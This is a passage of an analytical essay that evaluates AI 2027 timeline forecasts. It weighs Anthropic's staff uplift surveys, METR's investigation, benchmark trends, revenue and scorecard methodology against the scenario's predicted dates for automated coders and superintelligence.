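The forecasters expect Anthropic's staff to exaggerate, but point out that this distorts the growth rate only if the degree of exaggeration has changed. If staff always report twice the true gain, the real figures are 1.125 and 2.5, and the gain has still grown twelvefold. But the two surveys differed, as the September figure is a median for heavy users and the April one is a geometric mean. The developers in METR's first trial also reported a speed-up of about 1.25 when AI had slowed them down. If the true uplift in September was close to 1, the gain started near zero, and a doubling time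 measured from there means very little.

Using the mean instead of the median can make a large difference by itself. The LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread about an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) that reported a median of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. A few very high answers can produce that gap. The thread's author suspected that the figures were inflated.

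METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and asked the company to use larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options in its staff surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

The most recent figures are the highest. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company.

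The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Cotra says a labour uplift of 10 should mean that each researcher gets through ten days' thinking, reading and typing in a day. A manager with ten assistants doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done, because coordinating takes time and some steps can't start until others finish. Someone who runs a dozen agents might still answer "12", even if their output has risen by less than that.

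AI also changes which work people choose to do, which a reader on Redwood Research's blog gave as a reason to avoid asking about "work acceleration" at all. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff and interviewed 53. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. But 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. If an engineer does her usual eight hours of work and another eight hours' worth that she would have skipped, her uplift is 2 only if the extra work is as valuable as the rest.

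### Records of code and of who leads the work

Records don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own speed, but they have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies an uplift above 2 for its researchers. Eight times as much code would multiply output by $8^{1/3}$, or 2, if coding was a third of their work and code combines with other work as labour does with computing power in Cotra's model.

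Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One objection is that programmers now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Suppose a programmer used to spend half her time coding and half deciding what to build. If each piece of code still needed as much deciding, even instant coding could only double how much code she wrote. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code gets less thought, and it is probably worth less.

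Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures gives nearly 70% and just over 90% on those dates.

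The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would be finished 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be lower, because supervision takes time, or much higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out whether AI was speeding up the company as a whole. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, records of code, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

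The pace that METR reported is double that of March 2024 to October 2025, for well-specified tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in METR's view can't explain why it has lasted.

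*AI 2027*'s figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only AI's effect on research into algorithms, so a grader must convert METR's estimate before comparing them. She first removes the part that isn't due to AI, which leaves about 1.7. She then removes the part that comes from computing power, which gives an AI research uplift of about 2.4.

In the scenario, uplift is 1.9 in December and 3 in January, so it reaches 2.4 at about the turn of the year. On this conversion, actual progress in October was two or three months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated a lead of five months, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on the method.

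Cotra thinks the effect on researchers must be larger than the conversion suggests. Improvements take more work once researchers have found the easier ones, and AI has made them reach the harder ones sooner. An uplift large enough to double the pace of progress at first won't be enough to keep it doubled. She therefore raises her estimate for labour from between 4 and 9 to perhaps 10, though she calls this very uncertain. The new estimate is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement counts for less because METR did not think the polls were good.

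The doubling also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speed-up. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not met this threshold, and more recently that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends on the baseline, and METR itself warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

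### How far METR's estimate rests on benchmarks

METR measured the pace mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The best-known estimate of AI's effect on research starts from this composite of benchmark scores, so it isn't independent evidence against Newman's objection to such scores.

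Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI accounts for the same share of that smaller acceleration, AI research uplift is only about 1.6, which would put reality several months behind the scenario instead of ahead.

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were. If so, some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. If so, the figure for Anthropic alone is more trustworthy.

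The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in a note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason through problems, and they kept improving at that rate. Nobody attributed the speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so the acceleration of late 2025 may have come from the same change in training, made a year later.

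This seriously challenges METR's attribution. OpenAI's faster pace lasted without much help from AI, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR may have seen evidence that settles the matter, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. A second acceleration at either company would be much harder to explain as a late change in training.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. A single jump of 14 points on top of the old trend would also add 29 points in the first year, but only 15 in the next. dprkay agrees that METR's data are evidence against a jump with no lasting acceleration.

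Naam finds that, in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Anthropic's reported speed-up could also be right, because OpenAI's records come from a different company and count tasks that agents complete alone, whereas Anthropic told METR that its speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people.

METR lists further reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, which may exaggerate the acceleration, but it has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. The team also disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and most of them settled on a doubling only after seeing the internal evidence.

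Outsiders can't repeat that step, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

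### From uplift to a date

AI Futures Project's simplest model turns coding uplift into a date with three numbers. These are the uplift today $u_0$, the time $d$ that the gain above 1 takes to double, and the uplift $u_{AC}$ that an automated coder would provide. The wait is

$$T = d \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was really 1.2, the top of the range from METR's second trial, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings or about 33 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2029.

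The table gives the wait in months for other values, still assuming that an automated coder provides an uplift of 20.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 5.8 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The model's forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimate of today's uplift. Overestimating uplift by a factor of two puts the forecast off by one doubling time, or five months. An error in the doubling time is more serious when uplift is low, because more doublings remain and the error affects each one. The threshold matters less. Setting it at 32, as the team's full model does, adds three and a half months.

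METR's result would make a large difference if it is right. With a starting value of 5.8, the labour speed-up that would account for AI's part of METR's estimate, the wait from October 2026 is about ten months. But the five-month doubling time is based on a history in which uplift was around 2 in August. A forecaster who now thinks uplift was much higher should reconsider how it grew to that level, not just change the starting value.

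A commenter on AI Futures Project's post doubted whether any speed-up of human coders could show that AI was ready to work without them. If AI does 95% of a company's coding instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed, uplift is 20, but the company still can't produce software without its programmers, so it doesn't have an automated coder. One of the forecasters replied that AIs will take over coding gradually until they can do all of it, which makes uplift a fair proxy for how close they are. That seems reasonable while uplift is low, but the last few per cent of coding could take longer to automate than the trend suggests.

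Coding uplift also leaves out research judgement. P-Zero Research, a testing organisation, tried to measure some of this with TasteVal, which compared models with 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks, such as preparing training data. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but people had already chosen the problems. TasteVal is still a benchmark, though it comes closer to measuring research judgement than coding measures do.

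### Revenue compared with the scenario

Revenue is less direct than uplift but much easier to measure. The leading company's revenue run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in *AI 2027*. By September 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, above the scenario's $55 billion for the end of 2026. Revenue therefore took at most 17 months to reach the level that the scenario reached in 21, a pace at least 1.2 times the scenario's.

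In October 2025, Anthropic projected annualised revenue of only $20-26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. It is hard to dismiss the scenario's success as an easy prediction when Anthropic, which had its own sales data, was too low by a factor of 2.5 or more.

AI Futures Project also uses revenue to predict when the automated coder will arrive. It finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 17% per point. The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they use five to seven times a year instead. If an automated coder required ten times today's revenue, it would be 12 months away at tenfold growth and 14 to 17 months away at the slower rates.

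The leading company's revenue has already fallen behind the rule. It rose from $20 billion to $65 billion in nine months, equivalent to growing about 4.8-fold a year. The leader changed from OpenAI to Anthropic during this time, so the figure doesn't describe either company's own growth.

Anthropic itself grew faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined run rate of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's share was at most about $10 billion. Its revenue has since grown at an annual rate of at least twelvefold. But if a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's, the 29-point annual rise in Anthropic's index should have increased its revenue about 85-fold a year. Customers can't buy the unreleased models behind some of that rise, and any company would struggle to expand sales that fast. Still, Anthropic's revenue only weakly supports the idea that its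 models' usefulness has grown as quickly as their scores.

### What else moves revenue

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and customers can demand lower prices if several companies offer equally good models. A company that sells three times as much AI work at a quarter of the price loses a quarter of its revenue. A reader of AI Futures Project's post argued that capability could rise indefinitely while competition kept revenue down.

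The supply of chips limits how much an AI company can sell. If the leading company raised the share of its computing power that serves customers from the 28% in Dean's forecast to 40%, it could serve 43% more demand with the same models. It could instead keep more chips for research because its AIs had become so useful there, and its revenue would then grow more slowly as the forecast event came closer.

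Another reader trusted revenue least of AI Futures Project's three methods, because much of it in 2026 came from companies' trial projects and from computing commitments that suppliers had financed. The objection about supplier financing applies more to chip makers' sales than to Anthropic's, because when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, the money shows up in the chip maker's revenue. It applies to Anthropic's revenue only if investors or suppliers are also funding Anthropic's customers. Trial projects are a more direct concern, since a customer can pay for a year of AI before deciding that it isn't worth the money.

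Revenue would understate what AI can do if prices are low or chips are scarce, and overstate it if customers are subsidised or only running trials. Subsidised and trial sales would have to be large for revenue to have outpaced the forecast in *AI 2027* without a matching rise in usefulness. Outsiders can't tell how large they are from a run rate alone, though sales to customers who renew after a full year would be a good test.

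Newman argued on Second Thoughts that even revenue this high is far below what benchmark scores imply. An AI that could fully replace a million engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, would save their employers $200 billion a year. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $100 billion from all customers and all kinds of work. Some of the difference could be value that customers keep because prices are low, but much of it probably reflects work that AIs can't yet do reliably.

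Slow adoption is another part of the explanation. By the measure in Todd's scorecard, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. If AI halved the time each of those tasks took, it saved less than 3% of all working time. Slow adoption elsewhere need not delay the automated coder, because a single AI company can speed up its own research by using its models well.

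## What a score can say about the date

A grader can turn a pace multiplier into a date with one division. AI Futures Project places the automated coder at the start of 2027 in its scenario, 1.75 years after publication in April 2025. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the coder arrives at

$$2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{0.75} \approx 2027.6$$

which is about the beginning of August 2027. The table does the same for other paces. Its last column starts from the end of 2027, by which time the scenario has superintelligence.

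| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case, August | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | Headline grade, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's main case, August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Highest average, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
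| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 58% and 84% rows use the same fifteen predictions, so the choice of averaging method alone moves the automated coder by 11 months.

AI Futures Project got its later set of February dates, mid-2028 to mid-2030, by adjusting its forecasting model until the milestones matched the dates given by the division, and then adding slower growth in computing power and research staff. The model leaves out any help AI might give in designing better chips. Such help would bring the later milestones forward.

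The forecasters' own dates differed from both sets. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was then 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later, compared with two years later in the stretched scenario. Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, and he expected superintelligence about two years after that.

### The period that nobody has measured

The division assumes that the pace of 2025 and 2026 will continue through a period when progress is supposed to accelerate. This is a big assumption, because people did most of the research in the measured period, whereas AIs do most of it in the scenario's 2027.

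Suppose progress up to the automated coder runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, so the coder arrives in December 2027. If the rest of the scenario is stretched at the same rate, superintelligence follows 18 months later. If the acceleration after the coder instead matches the scenario's, it follows 12 months later. *AI 2027* allowed for an acceleration up to five times slower or faster than its own, which would put superintelligence anywhere from February 2028 to December 2032. The grade can't narrow that range because none of its indicators comes from the period between the coder and superintelligence.

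A low pace can also come from a fixed delay. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world was about four months behind in August 2026. If it stays four months behind, the automated coder arrives in May 2027 rather than August 2027. Telling the two cases apart requires grading the scenario at several dates with the same indicators.

### Whether the rival views predict different things

The grade measures how fast events are moving along the *AI 2027* path, not whether they will stay on it. Newman and Lifland disagreed about how much anyone can learn about the latter in advance.

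In his article, Newman compared an "explosive" view of AI's future with an "it's-complicated" view. He wrote that their predictions do not diverge until the arrival of strong AGI, roughly an AI that can take over people's work in general. Lifland replied on Second Thoughts that this would mean there would be no evidence until then, although much of the article tried to interpret such evidence. He expected plenty of evidence beforehand, but no "obvious smoking guns", and worried that people would fail to change their minds. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point, changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much", and said it was very important to look for whatever evidence there was.

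Bayes' rule shows what such evidence has to look like. Let $F$ be the explosive view, $G$ the gradual one and $E$ an observation. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

Only the last fraction can change a reader's odds. It equals 1 if both views make an observation equally likely, however impressive the observation is. The table gives an example, using invented numbers, of a reader who starts with a 25% probability for the explosive view.

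| Observation | Chance if explosive | Chance if gradual | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres doubles | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| AI research uplift passes 2 | 60% | 15% | 57% |
| AI research uplift stays below 2 | 40% | 85% | 14% |
| A staff survey puts uplift above 2 | 74% | 56% | 31% |

The last row assumes that the survey gives a figure above 2 in 90% of cases where the true figure is above 2, and in half of the cases where it isn't. A measure this poor loses most of the evidence, so the reader moves only from 25% to 31%, whereas the true figure would have moved her to 57%.

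I think this explains why both men had a point. Outsiders can measure indicators such as construction and revenue well, but believers in gradual progress can accept those too. Uplift separates the two views much better, but nobody can measure it well. A grade based mostly on indicators like construction and revenue can therefore help someone who already accepts the explosive view estimate when the explosion will come, but it gives anyone else little reason to change their mind.

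### What each side expects to see

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, was published in the same month as *AI 2027* and became the best-known statement of the gradual view. Later that year, the two wrote a joint essay with three of the *AI 2027* writers. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), traces much of their disagreement to what happens around the time that AIs automate AI research. The *AI 2027* side expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly at that point, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the gradual, year-on-year economic growth that came with earlier technologies.

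The most informative thing to watch is therefore whether AI research speeds up as AIs do more of it. Even so, a slow 2027 would not refute the explosive view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that the self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years, so even if it hasn't started by 2028, most of that period will remain.

Some of the scenario's successes look less impressive when compared with the rival view. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the assistants of mid-2025 would struggle, but Narayanan evidently didn't expect them to work well either. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he had said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The correct prediction is therefore no evidence for one view over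 the other.

### A list of predictions that could separate the views

In autumn 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, tried to construct a better test. It asked for early predictions that Anthropic expected to come true and its critics didn't. Anthropic had published almost none, so the post made some by shortening the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length, ending with Anthropic's "powerful AI" in March 2027.

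On this schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. The tasks AIs usually complete grow from a day's work in March to two weeks' in June and many months' in September. By December AIs do all the engineering. The author put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected a speed-up of only about two times by then. By September 2026 the two forecasts were therefore far enough apart that a grader should have been able to choose between them.

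The result depends on the measure. The post suggests halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate the horizon on tasks inside an AI company. In spring 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about eight months ahead of the trend the author had extrapolated. Half of that is at least eight hours, or a working day, which is roughly on the aggressive schedule. But in OpenAI's records, its agents succeeded on only 13% of research tasks of four to eight hours in March, and 35% in October. By that more direct measure, the aggressive schedule was failing badly. The two measures cover different companies' models and their hours aren't fully comparable, but the gap is very large.

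The June milestone would need a METR horizon of about 160 hours, ten times what METR's tasks could then measure reliably. The benchmark therefore reached its limit just as the two views began to differ most. Estimates of the speed-up don't show which view is right either, because they vary too widely. The schedule required a speed-up of about 5 in September, and published estimates ranged from 2 (Kokotajlo, August) to 12 (Anthropic's staff, October).

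The post also estimates how much one failed prediction should count. It assumes that Anthropic gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027, compared with the author's 6%, and notes that 50% forecasts often fail. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the odds on Anthropic's view relative to the author's should roughly halve (0.50/0.94). If it does, they should rise about eightfold (0.50/0.06), a larger shift because the author's forecast was more confident.

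### Whether good short-term forecasters are right about the long term

A grader could learn something about the date from forecasters' track records if people who forecast the near future well also tended to agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament on existential risk partly to test this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, among the 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This gives little reason to trust either group's long-run forecasts more, although superforecasters did worse on AI questions. The AI 2025 survey likewise found little link between respondents' timelines and how accurately they forecast benchmark scores.

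Another Forecasting Research Institute project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people in two groups that disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put it at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would have the largest expected effect on their beliefs.

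The same method could be used to choose indicators for a scorecard. In the invented example above, the reader has a 26% chance of seeing uplift pass 2, which would raise her probability by 32 points. She has a 74% chance of seeing it stay below 2, which would lower her probability by 11 points. The average change is about 17 points. The answer to the question about data-centre spending wouldn't change her probability at all, so that question doesn't belong on a scorecard meant to separate the two views.

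### The revision of November 2026

AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier, largely because of uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had, in significant part because the team now expected less uplift before that point. Eleven months later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that uplift was already large, and the team moved its dates earlier.

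Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest single reason for their November revision. They expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35-65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The team used several methods, and most of them gave similar dates.

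| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work done at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the forecasting model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

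This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's figures or on METR's interpretation of them. If Anthropic's acceleration is partly an artefact, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

METR's figures imply that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. The February 2027 date therefore comes from the few runs left after filtering out almost all the others, and such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model itself. The team looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusions.

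A forecaster could also have taken the surprise as a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would estimate a factor of at least 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true factor is that high, and in 10% of cases where it is lower. Someone who started from the model's 4% probability that the true factor is at least 1.7 should then raise it to only 25%. The forecasters plainly trusted METR's staff more than their own model. They may have been right to, since METR's staff had seen inside the company, but outsiders have no good way to check.

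Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Eleven days after the revision, Naam published figures on research tasks at OpenAI and Google that point towards slower progress.

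Zvi worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking to reach the end of 2028 with nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher. He pointed out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

The scenario has its superhuman AI researcher in August 2027. By the division at the start of this section, one would arrive between November 2027 and August 2028 at 70-90% of the scenario's pace, the August grade. That range was closer to the November forecast than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's own August median was, though the forecasters had given this crude method very little weight. This doesn't show that the method works, because nobody yet knows whether the November forecast is accurate.

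### Choices made after the results came in

A scorecard is much less useful if the scorer can change it after seeing the results. Suppose five indicators score 20%, 60%, 80%, 100% and 140%, an average of 80%. Dropping the lowest raises the average to 95% and moves the projected date of the automated coder from June 2027 to February 2027. The scorer may have a good reason for dropping it, but she is more likely to look for a reason when an indicator scores low.

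AI Futures Project left old benchmark and computing-power predictions out of its August grade. Other changes came from outside the project, such as when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of its faulty tests, or when METR replaced its task set. It makes little sense to keep using a broken benchmark just for consistency, but a grader can keep the old result in the record and show the grade with and without it.

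Changes in definition are easier to miss. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the team's forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been leaving them out. An older median and a newer one may therefore be answers to different questions, even when they come from the same person.

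The condition also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met. That would be fair, but it would be better to decide now how much slowing is enough to excuse a miss.

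The headline milestone has also changed. The scenario's first milestone was a superhuman coder, the August forecast focused on the easier automated coder, and the November forecast focuses on the much harder superhuman AI researcher. Readers who compare only the headline dates will misjudge how much the forecasters have changed their estimates.

### What a sound scorecard needs

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems with little effort by writing the scorecard before the results arrive. The scorecard should list the indicators and their weights, along with the version, test set-up and number of attempts for each benchmark. It should also state what happens if someone retires a benchmark or finds it faulty and, for a conditional forecast, what would count as a slowdown.

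Each indicator should come with predicted numbers from both the forecaster and someone who holds the rival view. Without the rival's number, a grader can see that the forecaster was right but not whether anyone disagreed. Believers in gradual progress have mostly not supplied such numbers, which makes their view hard to score.

The scorecard should report level and rate separately. According to the forecasters' account, it would then have shown uplift in February as about seven and a half months late and growing at close to the forecast rate, instead of giving it a pace of 17%.

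The grader should also publish the result with each category removed, preferably as a date, so that readers who distrust one kind of indicator can see how much it affects the result. Under the assumptions used earlier to recalculate the February grade, the published range of 58-66% puts the arrival of the automated coder between November 2027 and April 2028. Removing computing power changes that range to June 2028 to March 2029, while removing benchmarks gives a date of November 2027.

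Uplift should be reported as a range of readings rather than a single score, preferably by a grader who didn't make the forecast. With Kokotajlo's doubling time and threshold, the lowest and highest readings of coding uplift in August give dates for the automated coder that are more than two and a half years apart, and a single pace multiplier hides that difference.
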